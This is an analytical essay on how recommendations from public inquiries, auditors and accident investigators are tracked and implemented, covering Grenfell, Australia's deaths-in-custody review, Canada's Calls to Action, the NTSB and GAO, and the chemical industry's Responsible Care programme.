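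An accepted recommendation can remain unfinished for years. In 2015 the government accepted a recommendation for independent oversight of the deaths of mothers and babies, made by an investigation into maternity care at Morecambe Bay. Nine years later, Wired-Gov reported, a panel of experts working for the Commons health committee found that the government still had not fully implemented it.

Some of the blame belongs to the people who write the recommendations. An analysis in The Political Quarterly sorted the recommendations of three hospital inquiries by policy tool and found that most were "sermons", which urge people to behave better, often without incentives or sanctions. Sermons made up 89% of the recommendations on Ely Hospital, 66% of those on Bristol and 63% of those on Mid Staffordshire. The Bristol inquiry wanted the training of all healthcare professionals to be "imbued with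 the idea of partnership" with patients. That is easy for a minister to accept, but an auditor could not tell when it had been done. The Bristol sermons did not prevent the later failings at Mid Staffordshire, either because urging people to behave better does not work or because nobody acted on the recommendations.

### The case against automatic acceptance

The government has a reasonable case for keeping the right to refuse recommendations, since inquiries can give poor advice. Ministers also have to fund the changes and answer to Parliament for the result, usually after the chair's role has ended. In its 2025 response, for example, the UK government refused to let chairs alone appoint an inquiry's barristers, because that choice can greatly affect the cost. It also declined to promise replies within three months. Designing and costing a policy and getting other departments to agree can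 take longer, and an earlier government had suggested six months as more realistic.

The cost of inquiries is a weaker argument. Those under way in 2023–24 cost the public more than £130 million that year, and statutory inquiries completed in the previous five years took nearly five years on average. These figures support shorter inquiries with narrower terms of reference, but they have little bearing on whether ministers should act on the advice once they have paid for it.

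Better drafting would help both sides. Ireton, a legal scholar at Nottingham Law School, argues that recommendations should be realistic in scope, based on the evidence and written with implementation in mind. A Cabinet Office unit offers to help inquiry chairs make their proposals practicable, but officials may steer chairs away from recommendations that would embarrass or inconvenience them. Lord Bichard, who once chaired an inquiry, has warned that chairs should not feel pressured to make recommendations that are "convenient" to officials (Allott, 2025, *Lord Bichard*).

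None of this excuses Pickles's reply to the Lakanal House coroner. His vague promise gave her and the MPs nothing definite to dispute. If he had refused her first recommendation and explained that officials thought a 2006 revision had already dealt with it, she and the MPs could have challenged that belief in 2013.

### What had changed by late 2026

The government has at least been clearer about Grenfell. It and the other responsible organisations accepted all 58 recommendations from the second phase of the Inquiry, according to the UK government's *Grenfell Tower Inquiry Phase 2 Report Government Response One Year On*. The government publishes dated milestones for each one and updates them quarterly. The UK government's *Progress report September 2026* (2026), which covers these 58 and three left over from the first phase, lists 30 of the 61 as complete, nine of them since May. The government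 expects to finish the rest by the end of 2029. Progress is slowest on the recommendations about the construction industry. Only 9 of those 28 are complete, partly because some of the changes need new laws.

These are self-reports, and the government can report a recommendation as complete without showing that practice has changed. For example, it announced that it had "completed and fully discharged" two recommendations on emergency planning, citing a ministerial decision on how to intervene when a local body fails and a programme for refreshing guidance. Neither shows that emergency planners are working differently. The same report includes a more telling measure, the number of buildings made safe. At the end of July 2026 the housing ministry was monitoring 4,697 residential buildings over 11 metres tall with unsafe cladding. Repairs were complete on 39% of them and had not begun on 46%.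 The ministry also estimated that it had yet to identify between a fifth and a third of the buildings it expected to include.

Since the fire, the government has amended Approved Document B, which the coroner found so hard to use. But in September 2026 a wider review of building guidance was still under way, and officials were working through more than 500 responses to a consultation on further changes to the document.

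For other inquiries, the government promised a public record of recommendations made since 2024 and its responses to them. Baroness Anderson told the Lords that the record would mean recommendations "can never again be lost or overlooked". Most of the recommendations in the Thirlwall table were made before 2024, so the record won't cover them. The government will also be keeping the record of its own performance.

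Another remedy is for an inquiry to stay open after it reports. The Infected Blood Inquiry investigated how NHS treatment had given thousands of patients HIV or hepatitis C. After publishing its main report in May 2024, it stayed open to examine the government's response. By late April 2025, according to Parallel Parliament, the compensation authority had invited 475 people to claim, and 77 had accepted offers. The inquiry held further hearings on compensation that May and published an additional report in July. An inquiry that stays open keeps its expertise and its standing to demand a response, which the former 9/11 commissioners lacked. But Lord Aberdare pointed out that many chairs may be unable or unwilling to stay on, and the arrangement covers only one inquiry at a time, as do Australia's independent implementation monitors.

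After an inquiry into a failed renewable heating scheme reported in 2020, the Northern Ireland Audit Office began following up the inquiry's recommendations, using its right of access to departments. Civil Service World's *A better inquiries system is needed to deliver lasting change* says one of the biggest hurdles was getting evidence of implementation rather than departments "marking their own homework". Of the British arrangements described here, the Audit Office's follow-up comes closest to an independent audit.

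The 2024 Lords committee preferred a permanent parliamentary committee that could summon ministers, would cover major inquests as well as inquiries, and would have its own online tracker. Baroness Finn, for the opposition, feared that it might reopen arguments an inquiry had already settled, and suggested limiting it to accepted recommendations. That limit would have been hard to apply after Lakanal House, because the department could not say whether it had accepted the coroner's first recommendation. INQUEST, a charity that supports bereaved families, wants an independent body instead. Its policy manager, Rosanna Ellul, argued that Parliament lacks the capacity and institutional memory to track more than 3,000 recommendations, according to Beyond the Vote.

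The government has said that Parliament should decide whether to set up a committee, and it agrees that Parliament should have a role. A Commons committee is studying how that might work and should finish in early 2027. The Lords committee that proposed the idea cannot press for an answer because it ceased to exist when it published its report.

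## Deaths in custody in Australia and how completed recommendations are counted

In October 1987 Australia set up the Royal Commission into Aboriginal Deaths in Custody. It investigated 99 deaths of Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander (Indigenous) people in custody between 1980 and 1989. Its 1991 report found that Indigenous people in custody died at no higher rate than other detainees, but were far more likely to be in custody. The Commission's 339 recommendations therefore aimed both to make custody safer and to keep Indigenous people out of it, on subjects ranging from first-aid training to land rights. Nine governments had to carry them out. The federal government was responsible for 223, alone or jointly with the states and territories.

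The Commission wanted regular public reports on progress and gave part of the job to a national Indigenous representative body. According to *National monitoring of deaths in custody*, a later check by Victoria's Aboriginal Justice Caucus, the federal government tabled five annual reports in Parliament and stopped after the 1996–97 report. The government abolished the representative body in 2004–05.

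### Deloitte's count

In 2017 the minister for Indigenous affairs commissioned the consulting firm Deloitte to find out what had happened to the recommendations. Deloitte's *Review of the implementation of the recommendations of the Royal Commission*, which reached the Senate in October 2018, used four ratings.

| Rating | Deloitte's definition | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | Implemented, with no further action required | 64% |
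| Mostly complete | Significant progress, but not implemented in full | 14% |
| Partially complete | Some elements implemented | 16% |
| Not implemented | No directly related progress | 6% |

The shares are averages that give all nine governments equal weight, so a rating for the small Australian Capital Territory counts as much as one for New South Wales.

Between March 2017 and March 2018, Deloitte searched public documents, including the governments' own progress reports from the 1990s, and asked agencies what else they had done. It tried to confirm independently that the policies existed, and it did not accept every claim. For example, it rated the recommendation that police arrest people only as a last resort as not implemented in Tasmania, because state law contained no such rule. But in some entries a government's old self-report was the only evidence. The Commission had asked for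 proper meals for everyone in custody, including people held for drunkenness. Deloitte rated this as implemented in Tasmania because the state had reported in 1993 that it was.

Deloitte said it was rating actions rather than their effects, such as a fall in imprisonment. Its count, like the Thirlwall Inquiry's table of healthcare recommendations, could not show whether staff followed the policies it listed.

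### What the critics disputed

*Joint Response to the Deloitte Review of the Implementation of the Recommendations* (Jordan, Anthony and colleagues, 2018) objected to the review within two months. *30 Years On* (Anthony, Jordan and colleagues, 2021) expanded the case for the thirtieth anniversary of the Royal Commission's report. It argued that Deloitte had listed policies with little analysis of whether they were relevant to the recommendations, and had included some that governments had since reversed. Two of the five authors were at the Australian National University, which published both papers.

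One disputed entry concerns the Commission's recommendation to support children who missed school and the people caring for them. Deloitte judged that the federal government had "mostly" done this, and its evidence included a scheme that could suspend parents' welfare payments. A randomised trial found no evidence that suspending payments improved attendance, and the government ended the scheme in December 2017, before Deloitte finished its review.

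The critics also disputed the ratings for the recommendation that arrest be a last resort. Deloitte rated Victoria as having implemented it, citing the police manual and an agreement with Aboriginal organisations. Anthony and colleagues describe the case of Tanya Day, an Aboriginal woman whom Victorian police arrested for public drunkenness after she fell asleep on a train, and who died as a result of her detention. On the same day, the same officers took a heavily drunk non-Indigenous woman home. One case cannot show how often police ignore the manual, but Deloitte's method would not have detected the problem however common it was.

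Deloitte's rating of one recommendation on bail looks wrong even by its own description. The Commission wanted governments to check that people entitled to bail were getting it. Deloitte rated New South Wales as having implemented this through its Bail Monitoring Group, but noted that the group's main aim was to stop courts from granting bail too leniently.

The critics give good reasons to distrust the 64% figure, but they sometimes claim more than they show. They wrote that governments had implemented "very few" of the 339 recommendations, yet they discussed only about twenty and published no count of their own, so they can't offer a better figure. They also treat high imprisonment as evidence that governments have not carried out particular recommendations. Courts might have all the alternatives to prison that the Commission wanted and still imprison more people, for example because the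 law has become harsher.

### Checking one recommendation both ways

Recommendation 165 asked police and prison authorities to look for dangerous equipment in their buildings and to take steps to screen "hanging points", fixtures that a prisoner could use for suicide. Deloitte rated it as fully implemented by seven of the nine governments and partially implemented by Queensland and South Australia, although Anthony and colleagues say that Deloitte rated it as fully implemented.

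For New South Wales, Deloitte cited a police code of practice that requires officers to search cells before and after use. Deloitte also said, without naming a source, that all hanging points had been removed or screened since the Royal Commission.

The critics started from deaths in custody instead. In 2020 a coroner reported on the death of Tane Chatfield, an Aboriginal man held at Tamworth prison in New South Wales. The coroner found that hanging points were still a risk there and wrote that the Royal Commission's concerns about putting vulnerable Indigenous prisoners in cells with them "remain unresolved today". If Deloitte's statement covered prisons, this finding contradicts it. If it covered only police cells, the entry gives no evidence about the state's prisons, although the recommendation covered both.

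Queensland reported that 91.9% of its secure cells had suicide-reduction measures in June 2017, a figure that an inspector could check. Deloitte nevertheless rated the state's implementation "partial", lower than that of New South Wales, because it could find no provisions for screening or removing hanging points. The rating depended more on the rules than on the state of the cells, but it was probably right. The Guardian found that ten people had died at the same hanging point in a Queensland prison over almost two decades, despite repeated calls to deal with it. Across Australia, it counted 57 deaths at hanging points that the authorities knew about and had not removed.

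Working back from deaths is limited too, because a coroner examines only cells in which somebody has died. Inspecting a random sample of cells would have tested recommendation 165 better than either method.

Anthony and colleagues cite an analysis of the Guardian's database of deaths in custody, which found that police, prisons and hospitals had not followed all their own procedures in 34% of Indigenous cases and 21% of others. These figures cover only people who died, so they probably overstate how often staff generally break the rules. But they show that many of the agencies involved had procedures and did not follow them.

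### More prisoners and more deaths

Outcomes have been mixed. Deloitte reports that the annual death rate in prison fell from 0.24 to 0.11 per 100 Indigenous prisoners between 1990–91 and 2012–13. But the number of Indigenous prisoners rose from 2,046 in 1990 to more than 10,600 in 2016, and their share of the prison population rose from 14% to 27%. Anthony and colleagues put that share at over 29% by 2020.

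Deaths therefore rose even though prison became less deadly for each prisoner. Anthony and colleagues estimated that 474 Indigenous people died in custody between the Royal Commission's report and April 2021, or about 16 a year, compared with 10 a year in the decade the Commission examined. FPDN's *Disability and the Royal Commission into Aboriginal Deaths in Custody* (2026), a fact sheet from an advocacy group for Indigenous people with disabilities, gives a total of at least 617. If the two counts are comparable, more than 25 Indigenous people a year have died in custody since 2021.

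Deloitte's ratings fit this pattern fairly well. Prison safety was among the themes with the most completed recommendations, while alternatives to custody and Indigenous self-determination were among those with the fewest. The effect of the safety recommendations is hard to judge because the death rate also fell for non-Indigenous prisoners, though many of the safety measures protected them too. An average across all 339 recommendations hides that governments had done least about the problem the Commission thought most important.

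Ministers still quoted the average. NIAA's *Review of the implementation of the Royal Commission into Aboriginal Deaths*, a page from the federal agency for Indigenous affairs, says governments had "fully or mostly implemented" 78% of the recommendations, a figure that combines Deloitte's top two ratings. During the 2020 protests over deaths in custody, the minister Ken Wyatt tweeted that the figure was 91% for the recommendations the federal government was responsible for.

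In December 2020 the Australian government told the United Nations that the recommendations not yet fully implemented concerned progress reporting and data on deaths in police custody. Deloitte had written something very similar in its review, but only about coronial matters, one of the review's ten themes, and it had listed other gaps elsewhere. The government also called the review independent. Deloitte was an outside firm, but the prime minister's department had commissioned the review, and the federal government was responsible for about two-thirds of the recommendations it covered.

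New South Wales has since reviewed the recommendations about its prisons again, more openly. Corrective Services NSW publishes its evidence for each recommendation alongside an expert group's final decision, so readers can see the basis for each rating. On prison health care, Justice Health NSW's *Royal Commission into Aboriginal Deaths in Custody* reports that the state has implemented 16 of 20 recommendations and partly implemented the other four. The outside group for that review included many Aboriginal experts.

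### Victoria's bushfire monitor

After the Black Saturday bushfires killed 173 people in February 2009, Victoria checked its response within years rather than decades. A royal commission made 67 recommendations, and in May 2011 the state government published a plan that turned its response into about 300 actions. A law passed that year created the post of Bushfires Royal Commission Implementation Monitor, which went to Neil Comrie. The law required him to publish a progress report by July 31, 2011, and a final report a year later.

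The Bushfires Royal Commission Implementation Monitor's *Final Report* (2012) found that Victoria had implemented a substantial number of the recommendations but that some promised actions would take longer. The government extended the role of the monitor, Comrie, by two years. In a later annual report, he counted 250 of the 300 actions as complete and warned that the public was becoming complacent, according to Insurance News' *Bushfire complacency ‘must be tackled’*. When he finished in August 2014, he judged the state much better prepared than on Black Saturday, according to Victoria's inspector-general for emergency management (IGEM, 2014). His last report also proposed how to follow up the unfinished actions. IGEM published further progress reports in 2015 and 2016.

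Comrie also counted actions, using a list the government had written. If the government's plan had weakened a recommendation, the state could have completed every action and still not done what the royal commission asked. But Comrie checked while the work was going on, so he could report a missed action to Parliament within a year, whereas Deloitte had to reconstruct 27 years of policy from documents.

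But the results are hard to compare. Comrie monitored one government, and few people oppose better fire warnings. The Royal Commission into Aboriginal Deaths in Custody needed nine governments to act, often on contested questions such as who should get bail. Victoria evidently found a monitor useful, since it appointed another for its fire services reforms. The Fire Services Implementation Monitor's *Annual Report 2024–25* was that monitor's fifth and final report.

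A recent case in New South Wales shows why one check is not enough. In August 2024 the state's Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about public bodies, criticised the way prisons disciplined inmates. The prison service accepted all 34 of the Ombudsman's recommendations and sent regular updates until July 2025. The Ombudsman was satisfied with its progress, so a review in June 2025 would have recorded a success. Then the work slowed so much that the Ombudsman publicly called on the minister to act, according to the International Ombudsman Institute's *NSW Ombudsman calls on Minister to deliver reforms to the inmate discipline*.

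### Canada's rival counts

The disagreement in Canada is largely about what to include in the count. The Truth and Reconciliation Commission investigated the residential schools that had separated Indigenous children from their families, and in 2015 it issued 94 Calls to Action. The federal government has reported that more than 85% of the calls for which it is solely or jointly responsible are complete or well under way. The Yellowhead Institute, a First Nations-led research centre in Toronto, counted 13 of the 94 as complete at the end of 2023.

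Both figures can be accurate. The government's figure combines finished work with work in progress and leaves out calls addressed only to others, such as churches and provinces. Yellowhead's covers all 94 calls and counts only those that are finished. A programme that is funded but years from completion therefore raises only the government's figure. The Australian government's 78% has a milder version of the same weakness. It falls to 64% without the "mostly complete" recommendations, and that still includes cases where an instruction was issued but nobody had checked whether it was being followed.

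## How US accident investigators and auditors follow up recommendations

Two US federal bodies keep checking on their recommendations for years after making them. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates transport accidents, and the Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits federal programmes for Congress. Neither can force anyone to follow its recommendations, but each has reported that recipients eventually carry out more than three-quarters of them. Both bodies are permanent, so whoever wrote a recommendation, or their successor, can ask about it again the next year.

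### The duty to reply

The NTSB addresses each recommendation to whoever is best placed to act, such as a regulator, a state, a manufacturer, an airline or a trade union. It asks recipients to reply with a timetable for the work within 90 days, or 30 if the matter is urgent. Private recipients can ignore the request. The Board tells them in *Responding to our Safety Recommendations*, "We can only make recommendations and advocate for their prompt enactment."

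By contrast, the secretary of transportation, whose department (DOT) includes the federal regulators of aviation, railways and pipelines, must tell the Board formally within 90 days whether the department intends to adopt a recommendation in full, adopt part of it or refuse. The secretary must also report to Congress. The Board has 90 days to send the transport committees of both houses its comments on the report, and notifies them if the report does not arrive (FindLaw, *49 U.S.C. § 1135*).

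The secretary can refuse a recommendation and still comply with this law, but the law does not allow an answer as vague as the one Eric Pickles gave the Lakanal House coroner. Officials can also fail to carry out the duty to reply. In 2002 Congress passed a provision, now a note in the U.S. Code, ordering the secretary and the officials responsible for pipelines to "fully comply" with that duty, which suggests that they had not been doing so.

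In July 2026 the department replaced its 1994 internal procedures. DOT's *U.S. Department of Transportation Procedures for Handling National Transportation Safety Board Recommendations* (2026) requires each regulator in the department to name a liaison officer, meet the NTSB at least quarterly and report every year on the next steps for each open recommendation. These are the repeated approaches that Bowen recommended. The secretary's policy office also keeps a record of all the recommendations, the kind of register that the British housing department lacked.

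The law uses the word "refuse" when the secretary does not adopt a recommendation, while the new order has officials "identify barriers" that prevent adoption and explain them. The Board could learn more from this than from a bare refusal, since it can try to remove a barrier, but the wording could also let officials avoid saying no.

### From open to closed

Every recommendation starts as "Open—Await Response". When a reply comes in, NTSB staff evaluate it and Board members approve a new status. NTSB's *Status Explanation* defines the main statuses as follows.

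| Status | When the Board uses it |
|---|---|
| Open—Acceptable Response | The recipient plans to do what the Board recommended. |
| Open—Acceptable Alternate Response | The recipient plans something else that would meet the same objective. |
| Open—Unacceptable Response | The recipient disagrees or is too slow, and the Board wants it to reconsider. |
| Closed—Acceptable Action | The recipient has done what the Board recommended. |
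| Closed—Acceptable Alternate Action | The recipient has done something else that meets the objective. |
| Closed—Unacceptable Action | The recipient disagrees, and the Board sees no point in further correspondence. |
| Closed—Reconsidered | The recipient has persuaded the Board that the recommendation was wrong, unnecessary or sent to the wrong body. |
| Closed—Superseded | The Board has issued a better recommendation covering the same matter. |

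Other codes cover recipients who never replied, those who did more than the Board asked, and recommendations that events have overtaken.

Under this system, a promise is never enough to close a recommendation. An airline that accepts the Board's advice and draws up a good plan gets an "acceptable" rating, but the entry stays open until the airline has finished the work. Separating plans from finished work would be just as useful for tracking AI companies' promises. The Board also records which recommendations it failed to get adopted. The "reconsidered" status partly answers Falkenrath's objection to the 9/11 report card, because it lets the NTSB record that its own advice was mistaken.

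Anyone can look up a recommendation and its status in CAROL, the Board's public database, so slow cases are visible too. *Aviation Recommendations*, an undated page from PHMSA, the regulator of hazardous cargo, lists a January 2008 recommendation on lithium batteries as open with an acceptable response. If that entry is current, the recommendation has been open for more than 18 years despite an acceptable plan.

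A recent case shows what the Board accepts as proof. In September 2022 a DHC-3 Otter seaplane crashed near Mutiny Bay in Washington State, killing all ten people aboard. Investigators found that the mechanism that adjusts the horizontal part of the tail was missing a lock ring, so a clamp nut had unscrewed in flight and the pilot could no longer control the aircraft's pitch. The Board made three recommendations to the manufacturer, De Havilland Canada, and closed them in April 2026. According to NTSB's *Safety Recommendations*, the company had rewritten the maintenance manual to require a new lock ring whenever mechanics repair or dismantle the mechanism, added clearer instructions for assembling and inspecting it, and warned operators about unapproved seals that could make the parts harder to fit.

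The company did what the Board asked, and the changes address the cause of the crash. But the evidence consists of a manual and a message, which don't show whether mechanics follow the new instructions. The Board can close a recommendation to a manufacturer without inspecting any aircraft.

### What the Board's percentages count

In January 2007, AIN's *NTSB* (2007), a report from an aviation news outlet, stated that 82% of more than 12,100 NTSB recommendations had been implemented since 1967. Another 989, or about 8%, were still open, the first total below 1,000 since 1975. The NTSB had therefore closed roughly a tenth without implementation.

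The Board has now issued more than 15,800 recommendations. In 2025 it issued 131, closed 67 as acceptable and closed 9 as unacceptable, so 88% of the 76 closures were favourable. The 67 acceptable closures cannot be treated as a share of the 131 recommendations issued, because a recommendation usually takes several years to close. The Board also counts a recommendation once when it issues it but counts closures separately for each recipient.

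The 88% figure is higher because it excludes all open recommendations, including those that recipients have refused but the Board is still pursuing. The 82% figure is old, but it is the better guide because it covers every recommendation the Board had made by then.

Counting closed recommendations alone would overstate how many were carried out. In July 2019 the NTSB announced that it had closed eight recommendations linked to its list of priorities (NTSB, 2019). Recipients had done what it asked in four cases, found an acceptable alternative in one and exceeded the request in another. The NTSB closed the seventh after judging the response unacceptable. It closed the eighth, a railway recommendation from 2004, only because it had replaced it with a new one, which was still open.

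### Fifty years to stop a train

The Board's best-known campaign was for positive train control, a system that tracks a train's position and speed and applies the brakes if the driver passes a red signal or goes too fast. The Board began recommending this kind of automatic protection in 1970, after two trains collided head-on in Connecticut. The railways finished installing positive train control in December 2020.

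At first the technology was an obstacle, because railways had no cheap and reliable way to locate every train and send it instructions. By the 1990s satellite navigation and digital radio had made this possible, but it was still expensive. Railways also run trains on each other's tracks, so one company's locomotives had to work with another's equipment. This meant dozens of companies had to agree on compatible systems, much as the Oakland project needed consent from many offices.

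Cost was the harder problem. The Federal Railroad Administration, the regulator that could have required the system, had to weigh the cost of a new rule against its benefits. The collisions that the system prevents are rare, and installing it across the network meant equipping thousands of locomotives and tens of thousands of miles of track. When the regulator finally wrote the rule, it estimated that the costs would be about twenty times the safety benefits. The NTSB does not have to apply such a test to its recommendations. An official could reasonably have rejected this one because of its cost, since the same money might have saved more lives elsewhere.

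On September 12, 2008, a commuter train in Chatsworth, Los Angeles, passed a red signal and hit a freight train, killing 25 people. The driver had been sending text messages. Within weeks Congress passed a law requiring positive train control by the end of 2015 on main lines that carry passengers or certain highly toxic chemicals. Because Congress had already decided the system was worth having, the regulator had to issue the rule despite the unfavourable estimate.

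Even a legal deadline was not enough by itself. In 2015 the work was far from finished and railways warned that they would have to suspend services, so Congress moved the deadline to the end of 2018 and allowed up to two more years for companies that met certain conditions. The Board still listed "Promote completion of rail safety initiatives" among its priorities for 2016, to which DOT had to respond.

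Nearly four decades of recommendations had failed to produce a general requirement before the Chatsworth collision led to one within weeks. The recommendations were still useful, because they gave legislators who wanted to act a specific remedy and a long record of accidents that it might have prevented. The Board seems to understand that it depends on timing, since it has chosen its campaign priorities partly by whether "the climate is ripe for change". DOT's 2026 order is a more modest response to the same obstacle, requiring regulators to tell the secretary's office when a recommendation is stuck because of regulatory costs. A senior official then sees the dispute, but the cost-benefit test stays in place.

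### How the GAO checks

The GAO's recommendations go mostly to federal agencies, which are also legally required to respond. The head of an agency must send Congress a written statement of what the agency has done about each recommendation. Under the Good Accounting Obligation in Government Act of 2019, agencies must also report on older open recommendations when they submit their yearly budget requests, so an agency that has done nothing must tell the people who decide its funding.

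GAO staff update the status of each recommendation at least once a year. According to GAO's *Performance and Accountability Report Fiscal Year 2025*, they must verify what the agency reports, which can mean interviewing officials, obtaining documents, searching the agency's databases or asking its inspector general. A senior executive and GAO's quality office then review every recommendation that staff want to mark as implemented. The published rate counts only fully implemented recommendations as successes. Because GAO works for Congress and can see agencies' internal records, this process is close to an independent audit, although GAO is auditing the success of its own advice.

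Through 2024, the GAO published the share of recommendations that agencies had implemented within four years. This share was between 75% and 77% from 2020 to 2023, then dropped to 70% in 2024. In 2025 the GAO switched to a five-year measure, explaining that agencies kept working on recommendations in the fifth year, which had typically added about four percentage points. The five-year rate was 77% in 2025 and 78% in 2026, according to GAO's *Performance*, against a target of 80% in both years.

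Agencies had implemented 70% of the GAO's fiscal year 2020 recommendations after four years and 77% after five. The rise doesn't show a recovery, because both figures describe the same recommendations. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Reforming GAO for the Twenty-First Century* cites the GAO's figures for 2019 to 2024 as evidence that agencies have become slower to act on its recommendations. That conclusion is fair, at least for the 2020 recommendations. But the figures are weak evidence that agencies were ignoring more recommendations altogether, because the fifth year brought more progress than usual.

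Some recommendations take much longer than five years to implement. In October 2014 the GAO recommended that the White House budget office include tax breaks in its inventory of federal programmes. The office did so in January 2025, adding 174 of them, worth an estimated $1.82 trillion in lost revenue in 2024. The GAO's published rate still counts that recommendation as a failure.

The GAO writes to agency heads every year about the open recommendations that matter most. In 2025 it sent 31 of these letters, and for the first time it also wrote to chief financial officers and chief information officers at selected agencies.

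The State Department, the Department of Homeland Security and NASA together implemented 11 of their 56 priority recommendations, or about 20%, in 12 to 17 months. The State Department implemented six of 13 between April 2025 and September 2026, according to GAO's *Priority Open Recommendations* (2026). Homeland Security implemented five of 39 in a little over a year, and the GAO dropped two more as no longer valid, according to HSToday's *GAO*. NASA made no progress on its four, Legis1 reported. These results show that an agency head's attention does not guarantee action. The 20% is not comparable with the 78%, because the 78% allows five years and includes recommendations that agencies settled quickly, while priority letters include only recommendations that are still open.

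### Whether the recommendations are easy

A body can get a high success rate by asking for little. Replacing a lock ring is cheap, and a manufacturer has strong reason to agree to it just after a crash of its aircraft has killed ten people. *Understanding Why Federal Oversight Recommendations Stay Open* (Paul, 2026), by a former assistant inspector general, reports that recommendations are easier to close when they are clearly worded and harder to close when they address several deficiencies at once. Recommendations that match an agency's existing priorities are also more likely to advance. An auditor who wanted to look effective would therefore make small, clear requests for things that agencies already meant to do. The GAO has some motive to do this, since it judges its own performance partly by its implementation rate. However, it missed its target in 2025 and 2026, even with the extra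 year, which is mild evidence that it is not picking only easy cases or grading generously.

Negotiation raises a similar worry. Paul recommends regular contact and early briefings on draft findings to help auditors and agencies understand each other. These discussions can make an unworkable proposal practical, but they can also weaken a demanding one until it requires little change. The recommendation would count as implemented in either case.

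Zegart's 10% for intelligence reform and the GAO's rate both count only fully implemented recommendations, so loose grading does not explain the gap between them. But the two sets of recommendations differed in both difficulty and follow-up, and it is impossible to tell from this comparison how much each contributed.

Positive train control is a better test because the same Board that gets most of its other recommendations carried out also followed up on this one. The Board was about as persistent as usual, but this costly recommendation still went unimplemented for decades. Difficulty must therefore explain a good part of the variation in implementation, and the high averages are a poor guide to what will happen when a recipient has strong reasons to resist a recommendation.

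Not all the recommendations that get implemented are trivial, though. In 2021 the GAO found that the Small Business Administration had too few controls against fraud in its pandemic loans and recommended a comprehensive oversight plan. The agency added automated screening and checks against tax records, which the GAO says saved $16.6 billion by blocking ineligible or fraudulent applications. That was more than a quarter of all the financial benefits the GAO reported for 2025, yet the recommendation counts no more towards the implementation rate than one for a minor change in procedure. Congress and agencies can also solve harder organisational problems. By March 2026, according to the GAO's *Fiscal Year 2027 Performance Plan*, they had fully addressed 72% of the 2,148 proposals the GAO had made since 2011 on overlapping programmes and possible savings, though the oldest had been open for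 15 years.

The NTSB's codes offer some protection against weak substitutes, because a reader can find every case in which the Board accepted an alternative and judge whether it was good enough. The GAO's published rate does not separate out these cases. The GAO's "open" category is also less informative than the Board's. Paul found that agencies sometimes agree with a recommendation on paper without planning to carry it out, so it stays open while nothing happens. The GAO does not count such a case as a success, but a reader who sees only the status could mistake a refusal for slow progress. The NTSB can mark the same behaviour as an unacceptable response.

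Congressional attention may be why the GAO's questions get agencies to act. Paul calls it a strong motivator but reports that Congress has become less engaged with oversight. GAO officials testified at hearings 72 times in 2022 and 47 times in 2026, and the agency's budget request for 2027 would cut almost 150 staff. The implementation rate has not yet fallen, but it lags by five years, so the GAO will not know until 2031 how many of the 1,173 recommendations it made in 2026 were carried out in time.

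## What became of company pledges in chemicals, nuclear power and climate policy

When companies pledge to become safer or cleaner, usually no agency like the NTSB or GAO keeps checking on their progress. Chemical manufacturers, nuclear utilities and companies with climate targets have all made such pledges, and researchers have had time to study the results.

### Free riding and selection

In 1984 a leak of toxic gas from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the reputation of the whole chemical industry. The share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. Industry polls showed that people did not distinguish between companies unless they lived near a plant. In 1989 the Chemical Manufacturers Association, the main US trade body, adopted Responsible Care, a programme that had begun in Canada. All the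 association's members, about 180 companies by the late 1990s, had to take part. According to Jennifer Nash, who compared the environmental codes of US trade associations, such codes have appeared only in industries that the public and government distrust or consider unsafe.

Companies that share a reputation have a reason to act together, but each is also tempted to leave the work to the others. Suppose a clean-up would cost one company $10 million and be worth $100 million to the industry, because it would prevent boycotts and stricter laws. A company that receives 20% of the benefit gains $20 million, so it should pay for the clean-up, but one that receives 1% gains only $1 million and does better to free-ride, doing nothing while it benefits from other companies' spending. In general, a company that cares only about its profits will act alone if $sB > c$, where $B$ is the benefit to the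 industry, $s$ is the company's share of it and $c$ is the cost. Voluntary programmes therefore work best, other things being equal, in industries with a few large companies.

Companies also choose whether to join, and a heavy polluter may want the programme's good name more than a clean company does. If nobody checks what members do, a company can keep the good name without doing what the programme requires. Some scholars think peer pressure, new norms and shared technical advice can overcome these problems without formal penalties. Responsible Care was a good test of that view because it relied on all three.

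### Responsible Care and toxic emissions

The programme's six codes contained more than 100 management practices but did not specify the results companies had to achieve. The pollution code, for example, required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without giving an amount, so a company could comply by using less paper in its offices. Each year, each company's chief executive signed a self-assessment and sent it to the association. One of the association's board members described its approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), reported that it had never expelled a member for failing to meet the requirements.

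King and Lenox measured how pollution by Responsible Care members changed. US law requires factories to report their releases of listed toxic chemicals, so King and Lenox had data on 3,606 plants owned by about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. Only 130 of the companies were members in 1990, and 160 in 1996, but they owned about a third of the plants. The researchers weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity and predicted each plant's emissions from its size and line of business. They scored each plant by the gap between its actual and predicted emissions, then tracked how each company's average score changed from year to year.

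Members polluted more than comparable companies when the programme began, as one would expect if heavy polluters have the most to gain from joining. King and Lenox adjusted for size, earlier emissions and other differences, and found that members then improved more slowly than non-members. The gap was not statistically significant in a second analysis that allowed for fixed differences between companies. They therefore warned against concluding that the programme had made its members worse, but were more confident that it had not made them better. The industry's toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the period, so a member could truthfully report a large reduction that it would have made without the programme.

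The second analysis depended on the few companies that joined or left after 1990, which was a weakness. In *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, an early version of a later study, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger instead used the fact that companies decide whether to join Responsible Care, while individual plants do the polluting. If regulators in New Jersey press Dow Chemical to clean up a plant there, Dow has more reason to join, but that pressure should not directly change emissions at its plant in Louisiana. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger could therefore use conditions at a company's other plants to separate the effect of membership from the reasons for joining. The method fails if Dow develops a cleaner process in New Jersey and also installs it in Louisiana, though their statistical checks were meant to detect this.

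An earlier version of *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (2013) looked at 2,735 plants between 1988 and 2001 and found that membership in the chemical industry's self-regulation program did not reduce pollution per employee. Some of its calculations suggested that membership raised toxic air pollution by 7–9%, enough to cancel about a year of the industry's normal improvement. The published version expanded the data to 3,278 plants.

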